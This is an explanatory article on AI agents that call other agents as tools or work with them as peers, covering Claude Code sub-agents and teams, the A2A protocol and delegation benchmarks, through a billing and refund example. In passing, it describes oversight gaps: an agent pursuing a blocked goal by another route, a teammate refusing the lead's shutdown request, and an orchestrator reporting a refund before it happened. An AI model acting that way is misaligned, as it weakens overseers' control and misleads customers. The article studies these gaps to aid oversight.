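# AI agents that call other AI agents as tools, and how such chains are overseen

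## Agents, tools and the two ways of using another agent

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply) running in a loop. The model chooses an action, reads the result and chooses the next one until the task is done. An action may be a database lookup, a bank transfer or a request to another agent.

Developers divide work among agents mainly because a single agent performs worse as its job grows. Microsoft's *Agents as tools*, a guide for programmers, explains that a model picks the right tool less reliably from dozens than from a short list, and that broad instructions make it lose focus. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* nonetheless advises starting with one agent, because each extra agent adds prompts and approval points without necessarily improving the work.

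An agent can call another agent as a tool, sending it a task and getting a result back, or deal with it as a peer that holds its own conversation and that others can also address. The choice affects oversight, meaning people's ability to find out what the agents did and to stop or correct them.

Suppose a customer asks a company why their bill went up and wants the overcharge refunded. The company runs three agents. An orchestrator receives the message, splits up the task and answers the customer. A billing agent can look through invoices and account history, and a refund agent can pay money back. OpenAI's own sample code also uses a billing agent and a refund agent. The refund has higher stakes because it moves money, while explaining the bill only requires reading records.

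### Tool calls, the loop and the context window

Without tools, a language model can only produce text. OpenAI's *Function calling* defines a tool as functionality that the developer tells the model it can use. Its examples include looking up a user's account details and issuing a refund for a lost order. The developer gives each tool a name, a description of when and how to use it, and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs the tool accepts.

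A tool call is the model's structured request to run one of these functions. If the billing agent has a tool that fetches invoices, the company's application sends the model the task and a description of the tool. The model replies with a tool call that names the tool and gives the account number and the months needed. The application, not the model, then runs the code and sends back the output with an identifier that links it to the call. The model then either answers or makes another call.

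The application receives each call before it is executed, so it can check, change or block it. The developer also decides how much the model fills in. OpenAI recommends that the model not supply values the application already has. For example, a refund function can take no inputs, with the application adding the order number in code so that the model can't get it wrong.

An agent makes a series of such calls. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, which documents the company's toolkit for building agents, gives the example of a request to fix failing software tests. The model runs the tests and gets three failures. It reads the two relevant files, edits one of them and runs the tests again, and they pass. It then writes a short message without a tool call, which ends the loop. Nobody programmed this sequence in advance, since each step depended on what the last one returned. A harder task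 can take dozens of calls. *Orchestral AI* (Roman and Roman, 2026) describes much the same cycle for a rival toolkit and defines an agent by three components: the model, its tools and its context.

The loop can also end early. A developer can cap the number of turns or the money spent, although Anthropic sets neither limit by default, and the model may decline the request. Blocking a single tool call does not end the loop. The model receives the rejection in place of the tool's output, then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. A rule against one action therefore does not stop the agent from pursuing the same goal in another way.

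At each step, the agent works from its context window, the text a model can read at one time. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory, as distinct from the much larger body of text the model learned from. The window holds the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the conversation and every tool result so far, and it fills up as the loop runs. Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's current models, has a window of a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Even with a large window, accuracy and recall decline as it fills.

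When a conversation nears the limit, Anthropic's toolkit replaces the older messages with a summary, which may omit specific instructions from early on, such as a customer's request to "check with me before you refund anything". Anthropic's remedy is to keep lasting rules in a separate file, which the toolkit inserts into every request.

A second agent eases the pressure on the window, since it does its reading in a window of its own.

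### As a tool or as a peer

When one agent calls another as a tool, the first is the caller and the second is the sub-agent. The caller writes a task description, called the delegation message. The sub-agent works through its own loop, with its own instructions and tools, and returns a final text or piece of data, called its report. In the billing case, the orchestrator asks the billing agent to find out why the bill rose, reads its report, sends the refund agent its task, reads that report, and writes to the customer. The customer deals with the orchestrator throughout. Microsoft says that for the orchestrator's model, calling an agent is no different from calling a weather function. Both have a name, a description and an input, and both return text.

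A peer agent is one that other agents can address directly and that has its own state, conversation or owner. As a peer, the billing agent might take over the conversation and answer the customer itself (a handoff), or settle a detail with the refund agent without going through the orchestrator. The refund agent might belong to an outside payment firm. In a similar example from the A2A Project's *A2A and MCP*, which documents a protocol for communication between independent agents, a customer service agent passes a difficult billing question to a specialist. Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, stress that such an agent controls its own execution. It may reason over private information, and it can pause a task to request more input or an authorisation, while the other agent cannot see how it works.

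Jones and Blount note that the difference between the two ways of using another agent depends on how the agents interact, not on the underlying code, and that one system may offer both kinds of access. The company could use the same billing agent, with the same model and tools, as a sub-agent for routine questions and as a peer for disputes that last several days.

Some developers think the first arrangement is a mistake for most purposes. *Agents are not tools*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a tool as a function with fixed sets of permitted inputs and outputs, which gives an error if either falls outside its set. An agent's inputs and outputs have no such bounds. The two also differ in the states their work can be in. A tool call is under way, complete or failed, while an agent's work can also be begun but waiting on something. In the post's example, an agent told to update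 a customer's address may find that the company's records hold only email addresses, that a change of address needs proof, or that the account must have a phone number first. If the customer never supplies what is missing, the update never happens, even though nothing has failed.

*Agents are not tools* compares this to GOTO, a programming instruction that makes a program jump to another point in its code, possibly without ever returning. Programmers learned to limit GOTO to a few safe uses because it made programs hard to follow. By the same reasoning, the post would limit open-ended exchanges to the boundary between agents and keep tool calls simple. An agent should serve as a tool only where the caller has no outcomes to handle other than "done" and "failed".

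That argument is right about what a tool interface can express, but it does not rule out the practice. A sub-agent that lacks a phone number can say so in its report, and the caller can fetch the number and call again. The caller must not treat a returned call as a finished task. The application counts the call as complete because it has an output to match its request, even though the customer's address has not changed.

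### Objects and agents before language models

Researchers made a similar distinction decades before language models could use tools. In object-oriented programming, a program consists of objects. Each object holds data and offers methods, which are operations that other objects can run. In *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998) asked how an agent differs from an object, since both keep an internal state and communicate by messages.

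Jennings and colleagues distinguish agents from objects by who decides whether an action is performed, and sum up the difference in the slogan "Objects do it for free; agents do it for money." An object controls its data but not its behaviour, because any other object can run its public methods at any time. The decision therefore lies with the object that invokes the method. When one agent asks another to perform an action, the agent that receives the request decides whether to do it.

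When one team builds a whole program, it can design every object to serve the same goal, so no object needs to refuse a request. Agents from different organisations may share no goal, and an action that suits one may harm another, so an agent may need to refuse. The Contract Net Protocol, an early scheme that Jennings and colleagues describe, allowed for this. A manager agent announced a task, other agents bid for it unless they were busy, and the manager awarded it to the best bidder.

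The contrast is not absolute, because a programmer can write a method that first checks whether it should run. Jennings and colleagues conceded this, but argued that nothing in the standard object model requires such a check. They also distinguished two research traditions. In distributed problem solving, the designers build the rules of cooperation into the system from the start. Research on multi-agent systems, in the narrower sense of the time, dealt with agents that might already exist and that nobody had designed to work together. The company's three agents belong to the first tradition as long as the company builds them all. If the refund agent comes from a payment firm with its own policies, the second tradition describes the system better.

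Agents built on language models only partly fit the classical definition, under which an agent controls its own actions and internal state. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) compares them with that definition and finds that many current systems may be closer to distributed applications of language models than to true multi-agent systems. One complication is that what these agents do depends heavily on prompts that someone else wrote.

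A sub-agent shows this mixture. Its caller decides when it runs, as with an object's method, but the model inside can decline the task and decides how to do it. It has no stake of the kind the 1998 slogan refers to, and a refusal is more likely to come from its training or instructions than from a competing interest. For oversight, the sub-agent's freedom to choose how it does the task probably matters more than its ability to refuse, because its report will show a refusal but may not show how it did the work.

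### What the caller can know in advance

Programmers normally specify what a function does before anyone uses it. Wooldridge's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* describes the usual form. A pre-condition is what must be true when the function starts, and a post-condition is what will be true when it ends, if the pre-condition held and the code is correct. For example, a refund function might require an unpaid refund claim and a valid amount, and guarantee that the customer's account receives that amount once. A reviewer who reads the code, tests it and checks the inputs of a particular call will know fairly exactly what that call does.

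Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* distinguishes agents from ordinary software by determinism. Ordinary software does the same thing each time it gets the same input. For example, a function that fetches the weather in New York works the same way on every call, even though the weather changes. An agent may act differently even when the starting conditions are the same. If a user asks whether to bring an umbrella, the agent might check the forecast, answer from general knowledge or ask where the user is. It also occasionally misunderstands how a tool works.

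Suppose the orchestrator calls a refund agent instead of a refund function, with the message "refund the overcharge on this account". The message leaves open how large the overcharge is, which invoices count, whether to refund the card or credit the account, and what to do if the payment system returns an error. The refund agent decides all of this in its own loop. It may read records the orchestrator has never read, retry a payment, or add a note to the customer's file. Even if each of its tools has an exact specification, nothing specifies the order in which the agent uses them or what it uses them for.

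This freedom is also the reason to use an agent here. As *Intelligent Agents* explains, a fixed procedure assumes that its starting conditions stay true and its goal stays worth pursuing while it runs. In a changing environment that assumption fails, and the procedure may crash or carry on regardless. An agent can notice that someone has already refunded one of the charges and adjust. But because the agent has this flexibility, the company can't fully describe in advance what the call will do.

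When an orchestrator calls another agent as a tool, it receives only the final text. The sub-agent's reasoning, tool calls and retries stay outside the orchestrator's context window. Microsoft lists this limited visibility among the pattern's drawbacks, though the separation is partly deliberate because it keeps the orchestrator's window small. For developers who need to observe the sub-agent, Microsoft recommends tracing, which records its steps for people to examine. The orchestrator, however, has to decide what to tell the customer from the refund agent's own report of its work.

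## How an agent calls another agent as a tool

The orchestrator receives only the refund agent's report, and the refund agent has little information about the case beyond what the orchestrator wrote. Both limits follow from how the call works, and toolkits from different companies handle such calls similarly.

### One call from start to finish

The developer first gives the sub-agent a name and a description, as with any other tool. In the Agents SDK, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, a function named as_tool then turns the agent into a tool. OpenAI's example does this with a "Summarizer" agent for a research assistant, which stays responsible for the final answer. OpenAI suggests this arrangement when a manager agent should combine the results of limited tasks such as summarising or classifying. Its sample code with a billing agent and a refund agent instead uses handoffs, which pass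 the conversation to a specialist that answers the customer. A company that wants its manager agent to keep the conversation would turn both specialists into tools.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads a short file for each sub-agent. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the file must give a name and a description, and can also list the tools the sub-agent can use and the model it runs on. The rest of the file holds the sub-agent's instructions, which load only when it runs. Claude, the caller, compares the task with the descriptions and decides whether to delegate. The descriptions take up room in its context window, so Claude Code shows a warning once they pass 15,000 tokens in total. They also need to be specific. If the company described both its specialists as "handles billing problems", the orchestrator would have to guess which one can pay a refund.

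The caller then writes the delegation message. Claude does this even when the user has picked the sub-agent by name. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* warns developers that this message is the only content that passes from caller to sub-agent, so it must include any file paths, error messages or decisions the work depends on.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes how vague instructions caused problems in a research tool whose lead agent sends sub-agents to search the web. At first, the lead agent wrote instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic's engineers concluded that each sub-agent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. For the refund agent,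 that would mean an account number, the invoices in question, the amount the billing agent found, the card to credit and an instruction to refund nothing else.

Next, the application opens a new context window for the sub-agent. In Claude Code, this window contains the sub-agent's instructions, basic details such as the working directory, the delegation message, the project's files of standing rules, and a snapshot of the code's state. It does not contain the conversation with the user, the caller's instructions, or anything the caller has read. If the customer said three messages ago that their old card has expired, the refund agent will not have that information unless the orchestrator includes it in the delegation message.

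A rule in the standing files is more likely to reach a sub-agent, but some sub-agents never receive those files. Two built-in research agents start without them to save time and money, and developers can leave them out for other agents. Anthropic argues that most rules need not reach the sub-agent, because the caller still has them when it reads the result, and advises restating any rule the sub-agent does need. This argument holds for rules about the content of an answer but not for rules about actions, because by the time the caller reads about a forbidden refund, the money has already been sent.

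Claude Code also offers a fork, a sub-agent that starts with a copy of its caller's whole conversation and the same instructions and tools. Like other sub-agents, it returns only a final result.

The sub-agent now runs its own loop. Claude Code removes the tool for asking the user questions from every sub-agent except a fork, so a refund agent that finds two valid cards on file must either choose one or stop and put the question in its report. When the sub-agent stops, its last message goes back to the caller as the output of the tool call. The caller may shorten that message further when it answers the user, unless the developer has told it to pass the text on unchanged.

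Calling the same sub-agent again normally creates a new instance with no memory of the first call. The caller can instead send a follow-up message to the earlier instance, which then resumes with its full history.

### The four parts of a sub-agent

In *AOrchestra*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) reduce any agent to four parts, Φ = (I, C, T, M). I is the instruction, meaning the current objective and what counts as success, and C is the context the agent works from. Together they determine what information the agent has. T is its set of tools and M is its model, which determine what it can do. For the refund agent, I might be "return the overcharge to the customer's card", C the billing agent's findings, T a single payment function and M a small, cheap model.

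In Claude Code, a developer usually fixes the tools and the standing instructions in advance, and the caller adds the task. The orchestrator in AOrchestra fills in all four parts anew for each call. It can only delegate or finish with an answer, so it cannot search the web or edit a file itself. Each sub-agent returns a short summary of the result, any files or references it produced, and error messages if it failed.

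Ruan and colleagues treated context as a separate part, which let them test how much of it a caller should pass on. They took 50 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that call for web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and varied only the context. They report an average score of 86% when sub-agents got the instruction alone, 84% when they got the orchestrator's entire history, and 96% when the orchestrator selected what was relevant. These averages do not match their scores for each difficulty level, which imply 42, 42 and 46 correct answers out of 50, or 84%, 84% and 92%. Selected context scored highest in both sets of figures, but a lead of four tasks could be due to chance.

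The choice of caller made a larger difference. With Gemini 3 Flash as both the orchestrator and the sub-agents, the system solved 80% of GAIA's 165 validation tasks. Replacing only the orchestrator with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, lowered the score to 57%. Training the smaller model on about 2,000 examples of orchestration raised the score to 68%. A sub-agent that performs well in one system may therefore do badly under a caller that splits tasks poorly or leaves out information the sub-agent needs.

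### Nesting and limits

A sub-agent may call sub-agents of its own. By default, Anthropic allows three layers below the main conversation in Claude Code. Sub-agents at the third layer don't get the tool for calling agents, so they have to do the work themselves. Claude Code also limits the number of sub-agents running at once to 20, and an attempt to start another returns an error with an instruction not to retry. A resumed sub-agent counts toward this limit, but Claude Code doesn't check the limit before resuming it, so more than 20 can run at once. Developers can change both limits, and there is no cap on the total number of sub-agents in a session.

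Anthropic's example of useful nesting is a code reviewer that calls a separate verifier for each problem it finds. The refund agent might similarly call a fraud-checking agent before paying. In an interactive session, the orchestrator receives only the top-level sub-agent's summary, so it would receive the result of the fraud check only as the refund agent describes it.

### Where the likeness to a function ends

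A refund function that requires an amount will reject a call without one. But when an agent delegates the refund to another agent in a text message and leaves out the amount, the call still goes through, and nothing in the interface shows the caller that the amount is missing.

A sub-agent's results vary from run to run, as any agent's do, and its caller adds to the variation. Anthropic's engineers found that small changes to the lead agent unpredictably changed how its sub-agents behaved. A sub-agent's tools can also vary. In Claude Code, a sub-agent has fewer built-in tools when it runs in the background than when its caller waits for it, and the application usually removes the extra tools without reporting an error.

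An agent can stop partway through a task in far more places than a function can, and its output may not show where it stopped. When a sub-agent in Claude Code reaches its turn limit, the application returns what the sub-agent has written so far and marks it as partial. Versions before 2.1.246 did not add this mark. If a server error cuts off a sub-agent while the caller waits, the caller gets any text the sub-agent had written, with a note that it did not finish. If the sub-agent had made tool calls but written nothing, the caller gets only an error.

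Such an error is harmless when the tool calls only read records. But a refund agent could pay the customer and then hit the error before writing any of its reply. The orchestrator would see a failed call and might reasonably try again. The new refund agent would have no memory of the payment and could pay the customer a second time.

Engineers guard against this by making operations idempotent, which means they have the same effect whether they run once or several times. For instance, a payment system can refuse a second refund with the same reference number. *The Harness Effect* (Ali, Novik and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that makes delegation itself idempotent when a call is retried. The payment system is probably the safer place for the check, since every refund passes through it regardless of which agent asked.

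### Describing work that has not come back

By default, sub-agents in Claude Code run in the background. The tool call returns at once with the status "async_launched", and the report arrives in a later turn. The orchestrator may therefore get a result from its call before the refund agent has done anything. If it mistakes the launch notice for success, it will tell the customer that the money is on its way. When the caller's next step depends on the report, the call can instead wait for it and return with the status "completed".

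Anthropic states that Claude waits for the completion notice before reporting a sub-agent's results, and tells users who ask earlier that the sub-agent is still running. This is intended behavior, so a developer who wants a firmer guarantee could have the application hold back any message about a refund until the status changes. Even then, a "completed" status means only that the refund agent has stopped and reported.

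Under one combination of settings in Anthropic's toolkit, a sub-agent can finish without waiting for the sub-agents it launched. Any report that arrives later goes directly to the main conversation. The refund agent could therefore report success while its fraud check was still running.

Anthropic's 2025 research system avoided this problem by making the lead agent wait for each group of sub-agents to finish. As a result, the lead agent could not redirect them while they worked, and one slow search could hold up the whole system. Runs have since grown longer. For Claude Fable 5, a model that may work on its own for hours, Anthropic suggests that developers check on progress at intervals instead of waiting for the run to end.

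### Why developers use sub-agents

Agents most often call other agents to save space in their own context windows. Anthropic gives the example of a sub-agent that runs a full set of software tests and returns only the failures. Similarly, a billing agent could have a sub-agent read three years of invoices and return only what the billing agent needs.

Sub-agents also save time when parts of a job do not depend on each other. Anthropic's research system had to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. A single agent searched for them one after another and failed, but the multi-agent version found the answers by dividing the companies among sub-agents. Running three to five sub-agents at once, each using several tools in parallel, cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

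Developers can also restrict each sub-agent's tools. If the billing agent has no payment function, no delegation message can make it pay a refund. This is a firmer control than an instruction because it works even if the model fails to follow instructions.

Using sub-agents can also save money, since they can run on cheaper models than the caller. In July 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) told Claude to run every coding task in a sub-agent, using a suitable cheaper model. Claude saved this as a lasting preference, with the reasoning that writing code rarely needs the best model, while judgement and review should stay in the main loop.

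A system that uses cheaper models can still be expensive overall. When Ruan and colleagues let their orchestrator choose among models and revised its instructions with cost in mind, the average cost per GAIA task fell from $0.70 to $0.57 and accuracy rose from 72% to 75%. A single Gemini 3 Flash agent solved 49% of the tasks at $0.07 each, while the orchestrated version solved 80% at $0.79 each, about eleven times the cost.

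The same difficulty affects the best-known early result in favour of sub-agents. In 2025, Anthropic reported that a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with sub-agents running Claude Sonnet 4 beat Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal research test. It found that single agents used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. On a separate test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. The comparison doesn't show how a single agent would have done with the same number of tokens.

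### The case against sub-agents

The day before Anthropic described its research system, Walden Yan of Cognition, the company behind the programming agent Devin, published the opposite advice in *Don’t Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025). Yan imagines a request to build a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One sub-agent misreads its task of making the background and produces something that looks like Super Mario Bros. Another makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. The last agent then has to combine the two.

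Yan's first explanation is lost context. Sub-agents should see the full record of the caller's work, not just the user's original request, because earlier messages and tool results also shaped how the caller split the task. Even then, two agents working at the same time cannot see what the other is doing. Every action involves decisions that nobody wrote down, such as the choice of visual style in the game, and the agents' decisions may conflict. In the billing example, the billing agent might treat a mid-month change of plan as a correct charge while the refund agent treats it as part of the overcharge.

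For these reasons, Yan recommended a single agent with one continuous history, plus a separate model to compress that history when a task runs long. He made an exception for Claude Code because, as of June 2025, its sub-agents mostly answered questions instead of writing code and never worked in parallel with the main agent. Sub-agents in Claude Code now run alongside the main conversation by default.

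Yan's position has also changed. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) reports that some arrangements now work in Cognition's products, as long as only one agent makes changes and the others contribute information or advice. Cognition also lets one Devin manage others on larger projects, which took more effort. Managing agents gave more detailed instructions than their limited knowledge of the code justified, and they assumed that the agents below them could see the same information.

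Cognition's reviewing agent worked best when it had none of the programming agent's context, which goes against his earlier rule about sharing everything. This is partly because models notice subtle faults better when their context is short. Whether a caller should share its history therefore seems to depend on the sub-agent's job. A sub-agent that continues the caller's work needs to know the decisions so far, while one that checks the work may do better without them.

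In 2026, Anthropic gave reasons both for and against delegating to sub-agents. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) says that the harness, the software around a model, contains assumptions about what the model cannot do alone, and that these go out of date as models improve. By that logic, developers should move a sub-agent's work back into the main loop once the model no longer has the weakness the sub-agent made up for. *I killed my agent team*, a developer's account of giving up sub-agents, adds that Claude Opus 5, released in July, delegates more readily than earlier models, so Anthropic's guidance for it tells developers to limit delegation by specifying when it is appropriate. But Anthropic also describes Claude Fable 5 as markedly more reliable at starting and managing parallel sub-agents.

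These statements are compatible, because a model can become better at delegating and also need to do it less. The Claude Code manual recommends keeping work in the main conversation when it needs frequent exchanges with the user, its stages share a lot of context, the change is small, or speed matters. Much of the billing case fits that description, because explaining the overcharge and deciding what to refund draw on the same invoices. One agent with a large context window could do both. The best remaining reason for a separate refund agent is to control access to the payment function.

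### Measurements of delegation

Two papers from October 2026 measured how well current systems delegate. In one, Ali and colleagues at Writer, a company that sells AI systems to businesses, ran 22 tasks on six models, first with the company's old agent software and then with the new version. A panel of language models judged the results. The average cost per task fell from $0.21 to $0.12, while the share of tasks completed stayed about level, at 0.78 and then 0.81. The new version has sub-agents return a summary of limited length, but it also made many other changes, so the saving doesn't show how much delegation contributed.

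Only the new harness has delegation scores, because the old software could not delegate. Palmyra X6, which Writer develops, completed the largest share of the delegation tasks (0.86), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.85), Gemini 3.1 (0.70), GLM 5.1 (0.58), Gemini Flash 3.5 (0.45) and Qwen 3.6 (0.42). Writer also built the harness and ran the test, so Palmyra's lead of 0.01 is not evidence that it delegates better than Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap between the top and bottom scores is more informative, although the test has only 22 tasks across nine kinds of work, and only some of them involve delegation. The gap suggests that a harness which delegates well with a strong model may fail about half the time if a developer swaps in a cheaper one.

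Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *MS-Eval* whether models delegate at the right times. They selected 166 office and research tasks, such as preparing a presentation that surveys scientific papers, and wrote an ideal delegation plan for each. By their judgement, 89 tasks called for sub-agents and a single agent could handle the other 77 efficiently. Eight models did every task twice, once alone and once with specialised sub-agents available. For the runs with sub-agents available, the under-delegation rate is the share of the 89 tasks on which a model called none, and the over-delegation rate is the share of the 77 on which it called at least one.

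| Model | Under-delegation | Over-delegation | Success compared with working alone | Cost compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8% | 94% | 0.74 | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39% | 30% | 0.85 | 1.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 16% | 60% | 1.19 | 1.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 9% | 65% | 1.03 | 1.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 51% | 17% | 1.29 | 0.96 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 80% | 9% | 0.75 | 1.7 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 27% | 51% | 1.05 | 2.1 |
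| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17% | 57% | 1.02 | 2.0 |

The last two columns convert Ding and colleagues' scores into ratios, where 1 means no difference. They cover only the tasks each model chose to delegate, and the cost column is further limited to those it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol called sub-agents on nearly every task. It solved about a quarter fewer tasks than it did alone, and those it solved cost more than twice as much. Kimi K3 delegated sparingly and was the only model that improved on both measures. All eight models ran in an adapted version of Kimi Code, made by Kimi K3's developer, which may have favored Kimi K3.

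The wording of sub-agent descriptions also mattered. With general descriptions, DeepSeek V4 Flash failed to delegate on 53% of the tasks that called for it and delegated unnecessarily on 9% of the rest. Specialised descriptions made the model more willing to delegate but not much better at judging when to. It failed to delegate on only 17% of the tasks that called for it, but delegated unnecessarily on 57% of the rest.

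Poor timing explains only part of the cost. Ding and colleagues also gave DeepSeek V4 Flash the ideal plans in advance, and it followed them almost perfectly. It needed fewer steps than it did alone, but it solved about as many tasks, and each success cost roughly three times as much. This casts some doubt on whether the 89 tasks needed sub-agents. The plans favor parallel work and keeping bulky material out of the main context window, and following them improved speed more than success. Each agent had a window of 128,000 tokens, so a model with a million-token window might gain even less from offloading its reading.

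Across all 1,328 pairs of runs, Ding and colleagues found that having sub-agents available helped in 625 cases and hurt in 703. In 305 of the 625, the main agent called no sub-agent and found a better way to do the task alone. Where delegation did help, it was usually because sub-agents took on heavy reading or worked in parallel. In 124 cases, the agents succeeded but used more resources than necessary because the delegation served no purpose. More than half of the tasks that succeeded with one agent but failed with several did so because a sub-agent's failure carried through to the final result.

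## How agents work with each other as peers, and the cases in between

Peer agents can answer the user themselves and send each other messages that no orchestrator wrote, whereas a sub-agent reports to its caller, which answers the user. Developers set up peer agents in three main ways: one agent hands its conversation to another, several agents work as a team inside one product, or agents run by different organisations exchange tasks through a shared protocol.

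### Handing over the conversation

With handoffs, the first agent in the billing example only has to recognise a billing question and hand the conversation to the billing agent. The billing agent reads the invoices and tells the customer that a change of plan added a week's charge. The customer replies that they had cancelled the old plan before that week began. The billing agent checks, finds that the customer is right, and hands the conversation to the refund agent. The refund agent asks which card to credit, makes the payment and confirms it.

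A handoff starts much like a call to a sub-agent. OpenAI's Agents SDK presents each possible handoff to the model as a tool, so the billing agent transfers the customer by making a tool call. With a sub-agent, the application would run the agent and return its report to the caller's loop, but with a handoff it makes the refund agent the active one, with its own instructions and tools, and passes it the conversation. Microsoft (2026) offers handoffs in its own toolkit as one of four ways to combine agents, along with running them in sequence, running them at the same time and putting them in a group chat.

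The receiving agent can read the customer's own words and ask the customer questions, which most sub-agents in Claude Code cannot do. But no agent stays responsible for the whole request. The first agent gets no report, so it can't notice if the refund differs from the amount the billing agent found. If the customer also asked for a change of address, the refund agent has to remember this and hand off the conversation again. Two agents could pass the customer back and forth if each treats a question as the other's job. Any check the company applies to the orchestrator's replies must also cover the billing and refund agents, since all three now write to the customer.

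### Teams inside one product

Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature, off by default, in which several copies of Claude Code work on one project. The session that the user started becomes the team lead and launches the teammates. Each teammate is a full session and, like a sub-agent, starts without its caller's conversation. Unlike most sub-agents, teammates share a task list and write to each other directly.

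A task on the list is pending, in progress or completed, and it may depend on other tasks. The lead can assign tasks, or a teammate that has finished its work can claim the next free task that isn't waiting for another. Claude Code locks the file during a claim so that two teammates cannot take the same task.

Each agent has a mailbox for messages, which is a file on the user's computer. Any teammate can write to any other by name and can look up names in the team's configuration file. Claude Code confirms a message to the sender only after writing it to the recipient's mailbox. Each message has one recipient, so the lead does not automatically receive messages between two teammates. When a teammate finishes and stops, the lead gets a notification with that teammate's final answer.

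The company might use such a team for a difficult billing dispute. One teammate could check whether the price had changed, another whether the system had charged the customer twice, and a third whether the usage data were wrong. If the second found two charges, it could ask the third whether they matched two real periods of use. With ordinary sub-agents, the orchestrator would have to read the report of the two charges, recognise that it mattered to the usage investigation, and include it in a new delegation message.

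Anthropic recommends this kind of debate for finding the cause of a software fault, because a single agent tends to stop at the first plausible explanation. In its example, five teammates try to disprove each other's theories. Anthropic argues that the surviving theory is much more likely to be correct, but gives no measurements to support this. Teammates that run the same model may also miss the same things, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among five different investigators.

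Each teammate uses its own tokens, so larger teams cost more. Anthropic suggests three to five teammates for most work, and a single session or sub-agents for jobs whose steps depend on each other. Coordination also introduces faults that a single agent would not have. Teammates sometimes fail to mark a task as completed, which blocks the tasks that depend on it. Two teammates that edit the same file can overwrite each other's changes. The lead may start doing the tasks itself, or decide that the team has finished when work remains.

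The team keeps some hierarchy. Only the lead can launch teammates, and no teammate can become the lead. The user answers teammates' permission requests in the lead's session, although Claude Code approves their plans automatically. But the user can also open any teammate's transcript and instruct that teammate without going through the lead. A teammate can refuse the lead's request to shut down, with an explanation, though the user can stop the teammate anyway.

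Claude Code's shared task list resembles the Contract Net protocol, a bidding scheme that Reid Smith published in 1980 for dividing a problem among networked computers. Roles in Contract Net are temporary, because an agent that wins a task can become a manager by splitting it and announcing the parts. Claude Code's list has no bidding, so the first free teammate takes the next task even if another would do it better. This matters little when the teammates are similar, but it matters more when agents have different abilities and owners.

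### The Agent2Agent protocol

Agents from different organisations need an agreed way to exchange work, because neither side controls the other's software. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard for this. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), Google released it in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation in June. IBM's competing protocol merged into it that August. Version 1.0 became final on March 12, 2026, and more than 150 organisations support the standard.

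The A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is written for agents that may be opaque, meaning that their callers cannot see their prompts, reasoning or tools. Under its principle of opaque execution, agents cooperate using only the abilities they declare and the information they exchange. A payment firm could therefore offer its refund agent to other companies without revealing its rules for detecting fraud, but those companies would have an incomplete record of how the agent reached a decision.

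A client, the protocol's name for the calling agent or application, first learns what the remote agent can do by reading its agent card. The remote agent normally publishes this file at a fixed address on its website. The card lists the agent's skills, the addresses and protocol versions it supports, and the credentials it requires. Ghumare notes that an orchestrator uses the listed skills to decide where to send work, and compares the card's sample requests to product copy. An owner can sign the card so that clients can detect changes to it, but a signature does not show that the agent performs as described.

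Suppose the refund agent belongs to a payment firm. The company's orchestrator sends a message asking for the refund, and the refund agent creates a task with its own identifier. The task is first "submitted", then "working". The refund agent finds that the customer's card has expired, so it changes the state to "input required" and asks for another card. The orchestrator gets the answer from the customer and sends it with the same task identifier, so the work continues. If the refund agent needs further authorisation, it can pause the task again as "auth required". After paying the money, it marks the task "completed" and attaches an artifact, a result such as a receipt.

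The task could also end as "failed", "canceled" or "rejected". Rejection means the remote agent has decided not to do the work, either at the start or later. In 1998, Jennings and colleagues used this power to refuse to distinguish agents from objects. The protocol has a ninth state for tasks whose condition is unknown.

Once a task has ended, it cannot accept more messages, and a client that sends one gets an error. If the customer later complains that the refund was too small, the orchestrator must start a new task. It can reuse the earlier conversation's identifier and refer to the finished task, so that the refund agent can connect the two tasks.

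By default, the client's call waits until the task ends or pauses. Ghumare warns that this surprises many developers, because a wait that works for a five-second answer can make a 20-minute job time out. The client can instead ask the call to return immediately, then check the task from time to time, keep a connection open for updates, or give the remote agent a web address to send updates to. Several clients can follow the same task over separate connections, so an employee could watch the refund's progress on a dashboard while the orchestrator waits for the result.

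A client has limited control over what the remote agent does. It can request a cancellation, but under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* the request may fail. The remote agent can use message identifiers to detect duplicates but does not have to, so if a connection fails and the client repeats a refund request, the customer could be refunded twice. The same can happen when a sub-agent fails after paying. A client that loses its connection may also miss some status messages, so they are not a reliable way to send important information. The specification advises agents to deliver results as artifacts instead.

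In A2A, agents advertise their skills before any particular task exists, and the client chooses among them. The protocol does not include bidding of the kind Smith proposed, but a client can still collect offers through ordinary messages. In Jones and Blount's example, a restaurant manager urgently needs an ingredient, and the manager's agent works with suppliers' agents that can quote a price and a delivery time, or suggest a substitute if the ingredient is unavailable. A2A also allows extensions for specialised work such as payments. If the remote agent marks an extension as required, both agents must understand it. One payment extension carries proof that a buyer authorised a payment.

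### Whether to wrap agents as tools

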